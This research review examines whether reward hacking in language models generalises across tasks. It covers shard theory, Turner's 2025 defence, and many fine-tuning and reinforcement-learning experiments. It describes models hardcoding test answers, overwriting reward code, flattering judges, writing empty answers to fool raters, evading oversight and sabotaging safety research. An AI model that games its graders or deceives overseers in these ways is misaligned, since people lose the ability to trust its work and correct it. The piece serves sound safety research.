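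All of this depends on which situations the network represents as similar. A language model might have an internal feature for "something will score this answer" that is active in all three environments. But this feature isn't enough to select between writing code to the tests, agreeing with someone and repeating an event, because a different exploit works in each environment. It could usefully trigger only a response that helps in all three, such as working out how the scoring works. Specific exploits should therefore stay tied to specific triggers. Such a broad trigger should develop only if the model already uses, at least occasionally, a general procedure that can be tied to it.

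Habits could also widen by a smaller step. In a footnote to the essay, Turner suggests that training changes a network most easily along concepts it already has. Someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals. Likewise, a model that writes code just to pass the tests in one programming language might learn to satisfy any visible check, and would then have a toolkit. The theory doesn't limit how far this can go, so the prediction that exploits stay local also has to assume that the network's concepts keep the environments apart.

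### Turner's defence

When language models became known for reward hacking, people asked Turner whether this refuted his essay. He answered in December 2025 with *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, which separates two behaviours that he says a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues put under one name. Reward optimization means trying to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. Specification gaming means finding unintended solutions that score well, such as code that returns stored answers to the tests. Turner writes that nearly all observed hacking is specification gaming, while his essay was about reward optimization. He also cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude very rarely altered its own reward function.

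The line between the two isn't always clear. One commenter on the post mentions an AI that was told to minimise a program's running time and overwrote the timer so it returned zero. Another replies that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, but accepts that there are probably edge cases.

Even with a clear line, the defence doesn't establish that exploits stay local. All three exploits in the running example are specification gaming, and so, on most readings, is inventing references for the script. A model could look for flaws in every grader it met and never do anything that the 2025 post counts as reward optimization. So the rarity of tampering is little evidence that a model has learned local exploits rather than a general grader-exploiting policy. The 2022 essay's definition is arguably broader, since a model that invents references has chosen to get the reward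 without finishing the task.

Turner acknowledges that researchers have no reliable test for why a model took an action. A model that mentions reward in its written reasoning might want reward for its own sake, but it might also be using the word loosely to mean doing well, repeating how texts describe AI systems, or seeking reward as a means to something else. The same caution applies to Turner's conclusion that language models are not literally trying to maximise their reward signals, because this is a claim about motives and the behaviour he cites can't establish it.

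Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the 2022 essay on the forum, agrees with Turner that it isn't true by definition that models care about reward. But he counts the hacking of unit tests by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a real case of reward-seeking. He is unsure how strategic such behaviour will become.

### How broad the winning shard is

Turner no longer endorses his earlier argument that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started seeking it early in reinforcement learning, before it knew anything about reward. Language models already know the concept from pretraining, so by the essay's own logic, training can strengthen a shard that seeks reward. Turner gives two further reasons why he thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. Models may learn the stereotype that smart AIs chase reward and act it out, and developers could probably get a model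 to prioritise reward quite easily, for instance by telling it to.

With these concessions, the two sides nearly agree on the mechanism. A pretrained model can reason about its grader, that reasoning sometimes earns reward, and training can then strengthen it. They still disagree about how wide a range of situations will activate the winning shard and how wide a range of exploits it can produce.

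A shard can be broad in one of these ways and narrow in the other. A commenter on the 2025 post describes o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as "wanting" to solve the task and sometimes doing strange new things that training never explicitly rewarded, such as tampering with test code. The commenter thinks this happens only in certain coding contexts and probably doesn't generalise beyond them. If so, o3 has something like a search for flaws that only those contexts trigger, which is broader than a list of local exploits but narrower than a general grader-exploiting policy. The commenter thinks current evidence counts against pure reward optimizers, but that reinforcement learning could turn sufficiently smart systems at least partly into fitness-seekers.

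The order of learning also affects breadth. In the 2022 essay, Turner expects an agent to start pursuing things that have accompanied reward before it pursues reward itself. In the running example, these early pursuits would include the three local exploits. Once a local exploit earns full marks every time, training on that task can't strengthen a broader alternative. A broad shard can therefore grow mainly where the local exploits fail, so new kinds of grader should strengthen it more than extra tasks of a familiar kind.

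Turner gives another reason why agents might not pursue reward. An intelligent agent that cares about tidying up would foresee that pressing its own reward button would change what it cares about, so it would not press it. He thinks this is why people don't usually wirehead, meaning stimulate their own reward system directly. But the argument requires an agent with foresight and values it wants to keep. A habit of agreeing with questioners gives a model no reason to avoid learning more exploits.

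In a retrospective on the essay, Turner writes that he is less attached to predicting which shards will form. He now expects the most influential systems to be language models with tools and supporting software, and doubts that the networks themselves will be agents.

### Two public predictions

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't "spontaneously" turn a system into a reward optimizer. The 2025 post puts this as two questions with fixed criteria, and he expects the answer to both to be no. The first asks whether a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication will show a system that meets these conditions:

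- When it has a clear choice, it takes a higher reward signal without the finished task over the finished task without the higher signal, more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour emerged from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Unintended solutions to the task don't count.

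A yes to the second question requires a yes to the first and some evidence that the behaviour doesn't come from stories about misbehaving AI. Researchers could provide that evidence by replicating the behaviour in a model that never read about AI, showing that it persists after they remove the stereotypes, or tracing it to reinforcement learning through a credible analysis. The post gives no resolution for either question.

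A yes to the first question would count heavily against purely local exploits, because the system would have to pursue reward across diverse tasks. A no would be much less informative, because a model might write code just to pass the tests, flatter judges and exploit scripts in settings it had never seen, and still fail the third condition. Even that failure would be debatable, since someone could argue that invented references deceive the process that assigns reward.

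### Replies from critics

Some critics point out that a policy can learn to pursue reward even if the algorithm that trains it does not. One critic's example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the rewarded lever, and if the reward moves to the other lever, it keeps pulling the first until further training slowly corrects it. But if a network remembers its past rewards and has trained through many such swaps, then when the reward moves after training has ended, it pulls the old lever a few times and switches, with no change to its weights.

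Language-model training only partly meets the conditions of this example. The second network receives each reward as it arrives, whereas a language model usually gets its score after the attempt is over. A coding agent that can run the tests and read the results comes closer. The payoffs also have to change, because if the left lever always gave a reward, the habit of pulling left would earn just as much. The example therefore supports a general policy only when graders vary, and the compression argument depends on the same condition.

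Turner considers it unlikely that AIs will care about literal reward and discover it by exploring, but a commenter on the 2025 post finds this plausible. The commenter thinks many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably, and that those who avoid drugs may do so largely because drugs are a poor way to get reward. Another commenter doubts that a model in a well-built training system could discover, by exploring, how to overwrite its own reward. Either way, a model can exploit weak tests or a careless judge without being able to overwrite its reward.

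A model could also take control of its reward signal without valuing reward. The computer that stores the score is part of the world, so a policy that sets the right memory location to a huge number would outscore any policy that does the task as intended. The tampering policy might aim only to change that location. Whether training finds such a policy depends on how thoroughly it searches, how hard the tampering is, and which policies the network learns easily. In 2022, Turner advised keeping the reward button away from an AI until the AI can foresee the effects of pressing it, since an accidental press early in training would make further presses more likely. Tampering can thus be a local exploit, and a single case wouldn't show that the model had a general grader-exploiting policy.

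The motive for exploiting graders may also come from outside reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a 2023 forum post, imagines aliens who train a person to predict text by operating on the person's brain. The person wants the operations to end, and could end them sooner by reading the expected answer from a note card that a careless instructor has left in view. This is training-gaming, though the person may not care about the score itself. This case is difficult for the shard account because the wish to avoid surgery predates the training and would motivate the person to use any flaw in the procedure, whether or not a similar one had worked before.

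### What each policy predicts

No result could refute the shard account if every outcome counted as a shard, including one that examines graders everywhere. The table therefore lists a narrower version, which predicts that each local exploit depends on features of the environments that rewarded it. Evidence of a general policy would refute this version, but Turner could still be right about what reward does to a network.

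Two of the tests only weakly distinguish the three policies. One gives the model a task where no exploit works. A model with any of the policies may end up doing the task, and only its intermediate steps would show whether it had looked for a flaw. The other changes how developers describe hacking during training, as in inoculation prompting, which tells the model that hacking is allowed. That permission can become part of the trigger for a single habit, a toolkit or a general search, so less hacking after the permission is removed would be consistent with all three.

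| Test | Local exploits | Toolkit | General grader-exploiting policy | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A type of exploit absent from training | Does the task | Tries familiar exploits, which mostly fail | Finds and uses the new exploit | Yes |
| A distant domain with an obvious but flawed score | Does the task | Hacks if a familiar exploit fits | Hacks | Yes |
| No exploit at hand | Does the task, unless an old trigger sets off a useless exploit | Tries familiar exploits, then does the task | Looks for a flaw, then does the task | Mostly in the steps, little in the finished work |
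| New information about what the grader rewards | Changes little | Changes if the information points to a familiar exploit | Switches to whatever exploit now pays | Yes |
| More diverse training | Gains more habits, but hacks no more on new types of flaw | Gains more exploits, so more unseen tasks fit one | Hacks more on new types of flaw | Only on new types of flaw |
| Hacking described as permitted during training | May hack less without the permission | May hack less without the permission | May hack less without the permission | No |

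## Fine-tuning experiments on whether exploits transfer

The most direct test in the table above gives a model the chance to use a type of exploit that was absent from its training. This is hard to arrange with reinforcement learning, because researchers don't fully control which exploits a model discovers. Fine-tuning on examples makes it easier, because researchers can choose which exploits to train a model to imitate, then check whether it uses others.

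### A first test with multiple-choice tasks

The first study of this kind appeared in May 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers wrote eight sets of multiple-choice tasks in which a dishonest or otherwise bad answer could score highest. In the four training sets, the high-scoring answer was one that

- agreed with an opinion the questioner had stated
- agreed with a factual mistake the questioner had made
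- matched what the questioner believed about some events, although the questioner hadn't seen all of them
- carried the most points, in a prompt that listed the points for every answer.

The stakes were higher in the four test sets. In two of them, the model could take an unethical action, either to win someone's approval or to gain a reward. In the third, it could choose a program that did nothing except pass the given tests, one of which was wrong, over a program that solved the problem. In the fourth, it was an email assistant and could tell its user to ignore a message reporting the assistant's misconduct.

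In the imitation experiments, GPT-4 wrote the example answers after being told to seek human approval by any means. For each training set, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 75 tasks where a bad answer scored highest and 75 where the honest answer did. They tested it only on sets it hadn't trained on. They compared it with the original model and with a model that had imitated honest, helpful answers. They also tried putting 20 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Depending on the method, the hacking rate on new sets was 1.3 to 2.0 times the rate of whichever comparison model hacked more. The fine-tuned model hacked 35% of the time when it could reason privately first, and 25% when it had to answer directly.

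Training on the honest examples used for comparison also raised the hacking rate in most settings. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's safeguards. Comparing a hacking model only with the original model could make some of this effect look like transfer.

In a separate experiment, the model learned from reward instead of imitating examples. It wrote five answers to each task, a scorer picked the best one, and the researchers trained the model on those picks. They did this for 15 rounds, each with 100 tasks from each training set. This method, called expert iteration, is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Hacking on the four test sets rose to 2.6 times its original rate on average. The increase was largest for choosing between programs (19 percentage points) and smallest for the email assistant (1 point). The model also reasoned more often about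 how someone would evaluate its answer, which is the kind of habit that *Physics of RL* assumes will spread from one task to another.

The 2.6 isn't directly comparable with the imitation figures, because every training task in this experiment rewarded a bad answer, while only half did in the imitation experiment. Both results are also compatible with a toolkit of separate exploits. The model never had to find a flaw, because the prompt usually made clear which option would please the questioner or score well. The rule "pick the option they will like" covers most of the training sets and at least two of the test sets.

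Another result from the same study suggests that exploits transfer more readily to similar tasks. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 of its own answers that agreed with the questioner's opinion, and trained a copy on 500 unselected answers. The model trained on this single exploit scored higher than the copy by hacking on all the other sets except the choice between programs and the email assistant, which the researchers judged least similar. Training on four sets did raise hacking in the choice between programs. The greater variety may have helped, but that experiment also used a different training method and more data.

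### Harmless hacks and weaker graders

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) trained models on over a thousand examples of reward hacking on short, harmless tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. In one example, the user asks for a haiku and says that its score will depend on its syllables and number of nature words. The answer is little more than a string of nature words. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, these models then used new hacks in new environments, and some became misaligned more broadly. The effects were stronger in some models than in others.

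The trained models also preferred weaker graders when they had a choice. This is harder to explain as a set of task-specific exploits, because choosing a grader is a different action from padding a poem with nature words. It suggests that the examples taught the models something about graders in general, although preferring lenient graders is not the same as having a method for finding their flaws.

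In an informal follow-up, another researcher trained GPT-4.1 on the same examples and gave it harmful requests, along with a description of how human raters would score its answers for helpfulness. The model wrote answers that looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and its private reasoning contained plans to fool the raters. A judge model rated these answers as helpful. The follow-up's sample of the training data contains nothing like this, so the model seems to have adapted to a new grader. However, these are a few selected answers, and the prompt encouraged the model to analyse its situation before responding.

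### From minor harm to serious harm

A later study tested whether a model that learns to hack where the harm is small will also hack where the harm is serious. It used 8,993 tasks that OpenAI's o3 generated. Each prompt tells the model that it is in training, explains how a program will calculate its reward, lists the commands it may use, and makes clear that the available hack is forbidden. In one task, a drone surveying a fire site earns a point for each hot spot it records, and could earn more by starting fires itself.

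The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 tasks with minor harms, using one reward-maximising response to each. Half of the tasks included oversight that could catch and penalise bad behaviour. On new tasks with serious harms and oversight, the fine-tuned model hacked successfully 78% of the time, compared with 28% for the original model. When the researchers trained another copy only on tasks without oversight, its rate on the same kind of test rose from 23% to 50%, even though it had seen no examples of evading oversight. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini showed a weaker effect in the first experiment and no significant change in the second.

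The correct commands differ from task to task, so a stored sequence of actions couldn't produce these results. The model must at least read how the reward works and choose commands that increase it. But the prompt contains everything needed to do this, and all the tasks share a format, so conditions are close to ideal for a single method to work on all of them. An undescribed flaw or a task that looked nothing like the others would be a harder test.

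Human reviewers checked a sample of 50 tasks and found that 22 of the 25 hackable ones worked as intended, but only 16 of the 25 designed to reward honest behaviour most did. The large rise in hacking is therefore fairly well supported. It is less certain that the model behaves honestly when honesty earns the most reward, which is what distinguishes a reward-seeker from a model that simply misbehaves more often.

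### The same exploits in two model families

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, cleanly separates a model's ability to find exploits from its inclination to use them, which none of the experiments described so far does. It uses a library of about 750 programming problems called djinn. Each problem has a secure checker and a faulty one that accepts one of 26 kinds of exploit. A solution counts as a hack if it passes the faulty checker but fails the secure one. The problem descriptions contain hints, written to look like specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

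EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and the number of attempts per problem, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one run, the gap between the scores from the two checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because many apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the faulty checker missed. The models learned to hack faster only when the prompt told them to look for exploits, which EleutherAI considered too unlike normal training.

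It then turned to examples. It fine-tuned models from the Qwen 3 family and from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, passing through the data ten times, and tested them on the other 13 types. These are the approximate rates at which two of the models found the new exploits:

| Model after fine-tuning | Told to look for exploits | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 35% | Under 5% |
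| GPT-OSS 20B | 35% | 25% |

GPT-OSS and Qwen were equally capable of hacking when told to. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still hacked at about 70% of its instructed rate, while Qwen hacked at less than 15% of its instructed rate. Fine-tuning had significantly raised Qwen's hacking rate on new exploits only when the prompt asked for hacks.

The number and variety of exploits therefore can't alone determine whether a model develops a broad propensity to hack. Both models saw the same examples, and so had the same exploits to compress, but only GPT-OSS developed one. In the terms of *Physics of RL*, GPT-OSS may have started with a higher propensity, or its propensity may have transferred more easily between problems. The shard account could describe Qwen's hacking as a skill that a request to hack activates. Neither description explains why the model families differ, and the experiment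 can't show which part of their earlier training is responsible.

The reinforcement learning runs may also have been so slow because the models rarely hacked without prompting, so training had few exploits to strengthen. EleutherAI suspects that the two results are related.

It's less clear how new the test exploits were to the models. EleutherAI reports that fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when prompted. One exception was replacing part of the checker's machinery, which Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to do only after fine-tuning. The training and test types also overlap. In a follow-up, which splits the library slightly differently into 14 training types and 10 test types, three of the training types and four of the test types leave the expected answers where the submitted program can read them. Each set also has a type where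 a special marker in the code switches off the tests. A toolkit of learned exploits could work on many of the test types, so a 25% hacking rate on new types doesn't require a general search for flaws.

In this follow-up, EleutherAI reports that GPT-OSS 20B reached a hacking rate of about 61% on the exploit types used for testing. This figure is weak evidence of transfer because the model may have been trained on those exploits. The write-up describes them as absent from training, but its technical details list the test set as the training data, and the reported number of passes through the data fits the size of the test set better.

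In the follow-up, EleutherAI also searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, the reasoning contained no such word in 62.5% of 56 successful exploits, compared with 16.7% of 192 at a later checkpoint. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental and the later ones as deliberate. A model may therefore first produce exploits through ordinary reasoning, so a rising hacking rate early in training doesn't necessarily mean that it has begun to look for flaws.

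The difference between the families may not be a stable trait of either. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used an arithmetic puzzle with two editable files, one stating the problem and the other checking the answer. They fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to cheat, and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the check. Qwen 3 8B, which barely learned to hack in djinn, peaked at a hacking rate of 80–90%. Without the fine-tuning, most of the models improved at the puzzle and didn't learn to hack. Llama 3.1 8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even with the fine-tuning. The puzzle has only a few simple exploits, so its results can't be compared directly with those from djinn, but they show that a few examples of cheating can greatly change what a model learns from later reinforcement learning.

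### Learning to act like a cheat

A language model's pretraining data includes a lot of text about people and programs that cheat. Fine-tuning the model on hundreds of programs that trick their tests could therefore lead it to imitate a cheater, and so to cheat on unfamiliar tasks too. The model would then hack broadly without having compressed a long list of exploits into a shorter search procedure. Examples of one exploit might teach this imitation as well as examples of thirteen.

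*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary report from Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, shows that a model can become more inclined to hack without seeing any exploits. They trained models on one of two collections of invented documents that discuss reward hacking but never demonstrate it. Claude often hacks in the first collection and never does in the second. On tasks that tempted the model to hack, the first collection raised the hacking rate of Haiku, a small Claude model, from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. After brief further training on answer formats, the model trained on the first collection was also more likely to flatter users about politics. It tried to overwrite the tests on programming problems in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on neither collection.

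These changes are modest, given that the first collection contained about 150 million tokens (the word fragments that models read). More realistic training afterwards removed the increase in overwritten tests and weakened most of the other effects. But descriptions of what Claude is like were enough to increase hacking on several kinds of task, without any list of exploits to compress.

How researchers frame the training examples also matters. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports fine-tuning a small Qwen model entirely on examples of a hack, with a request for the hack added to the training prompts. With two of the four requests tested, the model performed better than before fine-tuning. If exploits spread simply because training rewarded or demonstrated them, adding a request shouldn't make so much difference. The result would make sense if the model also learns from an example what sort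 of assistant would give that answer unasked.

The study of minor and serious harms offers some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Its authors argue that a model that had simply become generally misaligned would also have misbehaved where hacking didn't increase its reward, and theirs mostly did not. However, their training data consisted of reward-maximising responses, which were honest wherever honesty earned the most reward. A model could have learned to play a reward-maximising assistant from this data, and the prompts may have encouraged it to do so, since they state that the model is in training and describe its reward in detail.

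Results from imitation may also fail to carry over to reinforcement learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that inoculation prompting worked only partially when models discovered the hack themselves, with hacking rates still averaging between 23% and 45% depending on the system prompt. The paper suggests this is because examples teach a behaviour directly, while reward gives only sparse feedback. The transfer of exploits could differ between the two training methods in the same way. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned hacks tied to particular contexts and sometimes found new ones, without becoming a cheat more generally.

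### Variety and quantity

No published experiment seems to vary the number of exploit types while holding the amount of data fixed. The djinn experiments vary the model, and the 2024 study compares training on one set with training on four but doesn't match the method or the amount of data. These fine-tuning studies therefore don't test the compression argument's central claim that more kinds of exploit make the general policy more likely.

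In the nearest comparison, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning data at 2,000 examples, varied the share that contained cheating, and then applied reinforcement learning as before. When 5% of the examples contained cheating, a small Qwen 2.5 model's hacking rate levelled off at about 19%, and a code-specialised version's at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both reached roughly 45–52%. A small Llama model ended near 80% whatever the share, but got there sooner when the share was higher.

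This result makes it harder to interpret any study that adds new types of exploit by adding examples. An increase in hacking could come from the greater variety or from the larger number of cheating examples. The examples can also determine which exploit a model prefers. A Qwen 2.5 model trained on them cheated almost entirely by disabling the check, while a smaller one that learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone cheated by changing the problem's target number. The models also differ in size, but it looks more like each learned its own habit than like both searched for exploits in the same way.

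A better test would train three copies of one model on, say, 400 cheating examples each. The first copy would see 400 examples of one type, the second 80 of each of five types, and the third 20 of each of twenty types. All three would then be tested on the same new exploits, with and without an instruction to hack. If variety creates a general propensity, unprompted hacking should rise from the first copy to the third, even on exploits unlike any in training. If the model instead learns a toolkit of separate exploits, hacking should rise mainly on exploits that resemble one of the twenty types. If the examples mostly teach the model to act like a cheat, all three copies might hack about equally often.

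## Reinforcement learning experiments on many hackable environments

In real training, a model has to find an exploit by itself before reward can strengthen it. Fine-tuning on chosen examples skips this step. Reinforcement learning experiments include it, which makes them harder to control, so researchers have usually helped the models find exploits by ordering the tasks, describing the exploits or supplying a few examples. Each kind of help may also affect how far hacking spreads.

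### From flattery to tampering

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a series of increasingly serious exploits, then tested whether the models would go on to rewrite their own reward function. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on five tasks adapted from the original:

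- The model answers a philosophical question and scores well by agreeing with the user's views.
- It rates a user's weak poems and scores well by being generous.
- It checks whether a list of preparations is complete and scores well by falsely reporting that it is. A note in the file warns that the user will check.
- It does the same task without the note.
- It has to find out how many training episodes have taken place, which no file records. It can score well only by changing the code that computes its reward and getting past a test that guards this code.

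The model trains on the first four tasks in order, and the fifth is only a test. In the original experiment, seven of 32,768 attempts at the fifth task fully succeeded, or about one in 4,700. This number may leave out attempts that changed the reward code but failed the test guarding it. One critic also thought some of the seven were harmless, and quoted a transcript in which the model says it has had enough fun getting the maximum reward and returns to its original task.

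Each exploit in the series resembles the one before it, and the last task gives the model access to its own reward code. A model with a strong general policy of exploiting graders should have tampered with that code far more often than this one did, unless it lacked the skill.

With the original training method, GPT-4o mini never tampered with its reward. In two of three runs, McKee-Reid and colleagues had to stop after the second task because the model produced too few successful answers to the third. They then changed how they collected training data, letting the model make up to five attempts in a row. After each low-scoring attempt, they showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. The model then tampered with its reward in two of three runs, though very rarely.

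Models with no training on these tasks also found exploits more often when they could reflect. GPT-4o mini never found the exploit in the fourth task in 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2% of the sequences where it could reflect between attempts. Among the more capable models, the rate rose from almost zero to as much as 97%. These models could therefore already look for a flaw once they saw that their reward was low and were prompted to think about it. Training might produce a general grader-exploiting policy in such a model just by making it search unprompted.

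### Spread from a single kind of task

In the Countdown-Code experiments, where models could solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with its files, only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether cheating on the puzzle spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They used three Qwen models trained on the puzzle with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models could see at most three of the tests for each problem. An AI monitor then judged which solutions that passed those tests had cheated, for example by storing the expected answers. Its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers.

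The share of passing solutions that cheated rose from 4% before any training on the puzzle to 41% afterwards for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Qwen 3 8B, the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning, so reward increased cheating in this model when the examples alone had not.

Worse programming is unlikely to explain most of the increase from 4% to 41%. These are shares of passing solutions, so they would also rise if the model became worse at honest programming. But without any additional cheating, the number of honest passes would have to fall by about 94% to produce this increase.

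Training on the puzzle taught the models to disable its check, whereas on HumanEval they hardcoded answers to the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a disposition to exploit whatever gets rewarded, not just one technique. However, hardcoding visible answers is a common shortcut that the models occasionally used before training. The results would look the same if training had only made them more likely to use shortcuts they already knew. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a propensity to exploit can spread from a single environment, but little evidence that the models learned to search for flaws.

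Both of these tasks involve code, but Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, report hacking that spread between less similar tasks. They study three exploits: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), padding answers, and gaming the visible tests in programming tasks. A model's rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7% after training on code gaming alone, and its rate of code gaming rose from 4.2% to 28.3% after training on sycophancy alone.

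The training was unusual, however. Beigi and colleagues trained this model, which they call the Hacker, against a second network, the Auditor, whose job is to detect exploits. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the Hacker's reward was

$$R_\theta(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y),$$

where $R_\theta$ is the score from a fixed reward model and $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. A response that the Auditor rated 90% likely to be genuine lost about 0.05 points, and one that it rated 10% likely lost about 1.15. A further penalty kept the Hacker from drifting too far from its starting point.

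The Hacker was therefore rewarded for exploits that also looked genuine. This may have encouraged a plausible, agreeable style that works in any domain, which ordinary training on weak tests might not do. The experiment also compares the Hacker with the model before this training. A copy trained for as long on sound rewards would have been a better comparison, because the 2024 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo found that even training on honest answers usually raised hacking.

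A Hacker trained on all three exploits reached 68.9% for sycophancy and 59.7% for code gaming. Beigi and colleagues take this as a sign that experience with different exploits compounds. However, this Hacker had trained on both exploits, so the figures can't show whether variety helps with new ones.

The Auditor's results suggest that there are separate kinds of exploit. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at detecting padding, and vice versa, with accuracy scores of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Scores for transfer between either of these and code gaming were only 0.55 to 0.62. Code gaming apparently looks quite different from flattery inside the reward model. The Hacker's tendency to exploit still spread between the two, which would be surprising if the Hacker had learned only habits tied to what the tasks have in common.

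### Training on a wide range of exploits

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, posted by Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov in June 2026, is the closest existing test of whether varied exploits produce a general policy. They trained two models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on a large set of hackable coding environments. The set included existing programming tasks, a few of them edited to make their flaws more interesting, and new tasks designed around particular flaws.

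Earlier experiments mostly had between one and three exploits, which worked on every problem. These environments need more than a handful of different strategies, and some of the exploits depend on the details of the problem. Yudelson and Ivanov never told the models which exploits existed, but ordered the environments to encourage discovery. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily.

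After training, both models hacked reliably in these environments. GPT-OSS usually wrote in its reasoning that it could cheat, then reasoned at length about how. Kimi never wrote that it was going to cheat, and most often hardcoded the expected outputs.

In one set of training problems, the tests worked differently from problem to problem, to prevent any single exploit from defeating them all. Both models still found one that did, by interfering with a program that every test relied on. It didn't become the most common exploit, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with longer training. This complicates the compression argument, because a universal exploit is shorter than a list of local exploits and probably shorter than a procedure for finding flaws. A bias towards compact policies could therefore favour the universal exploit over a general search. And because one exploit can work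 on every problem, counting the flaws that researchers put into their environments can overstate how many exploits a model has to learn.

### What spread and what did not

In environments they had not trained on, the trained models also attempted exploits much more often than the untrained ones, and succeeded more often. These environments included the harmless tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, a chess task in which a model can cheat against a strong engine, and ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass.

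In one new environment, the model could speed up a calculation by using more processors than it was allowed. The model became steadily more inclined to hack this environment as it trained on the others. It mostly did so by doing long calculations in advance so that the timer didn't count them, an exploit Yudelson and Ivanov hadn't expected. However, they also list calculating answers before a timer starts among the exploits that appeared in training, so the model may have been reusing a familiar exploit in a new environment.

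Other results were weaker than expected. The researchers thought the models would hack every time in one environment similar to some of the training ones, but the exploit seemed too difficult for them. Transcripts from the new environments often show a model trying the first exploit it thought of and then stopping. Sometimes that exploit was enough, but at other times the model had misunderstood what the environment rewarded.

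A maze task shows the gap most clearly. The model could have searched the file system, found the code that computed its reward and noticed the flaw in it. It often made little effort to look, but on the few occasions when it did look, it exploited the flaw. In a number-guessing task, both models took the most highly rewarded action once they had found it, but they rarely explored enough to find it.

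Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of reusable exploits and a slight preference for using them over honest work. The gains were largest on tasks similar to the training environments and on tasks with fairly obvious scoring. They argue that a general drive for reward would have produced fairly even gains wherever a model could game the score.

The transcripts make this conclusion more convincing than the hacking rates alone would, because they show whether a model looked for a flaw. In the maze, the model mostly didn't look, but it could use the flaw when it did. But where a model misread what it would be rewarded for, it may have been looking for a flaw and doing it poorly.

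Training may have done little to encourage long searches. If one of a few familiar exploits usually works on the first try, searching further earns no extra reward. Yudelson and Ivanov also used a slight length penalty, which may have discouraged exploration.

A toolkit of separate exploits could still develop into a general search for exploits with further training. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model inspects its grader in 5% of attempts and each group in training contains 16 attempts. About 56% of groups would then include at least one inspection. If inspection reveals an exploit that earns more reward than the other attempts, training has many opportunities to reinforce inspection. A model that rarely searches, but succeeds when it does, could therefore change quickly in the right environments.

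Yudelson and Ivanov also caution that almost all the environments involve software, and that the models hacked much more often on software tasks than on others. The exploits may simply have suited those tasks best. But hacking also increased on the parts of *School of Reward Hacks* that don't involve software, which suggests that something broader than coding habits generalized too.

The training may also have been too short or poorly tuned. Kimi was harder to train than GPT-OSS and was less likely to hack at the start, and it never discovered the exploits in one set of programming tasks. Near the end of its run, GPT-OSS began producing random text in a small fraction of attempts. Yudelson and Ivanov discarded that part of the run, but they warn that the underlying problem could have affected earlier versions of the model in subtler ways.

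### Two predictions about variety

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom apply the simplicity argument to their own experiments at the UK AI Security Institute. They suggest that memorising each hack is the simplest solution when training rewards only a few, but that a general circuit for seeking reward becomes simplest when the hacks are very diverse.

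They suggest this may be why their results were weaker than those of a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. The Anthropic team trained Claude models on coding environments from the company's real training, after either training them on invented documents describing the exploits or describing the exploits in the prompt. Models that learned to hack went on to misbehave more widely, such as by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code for safety research.

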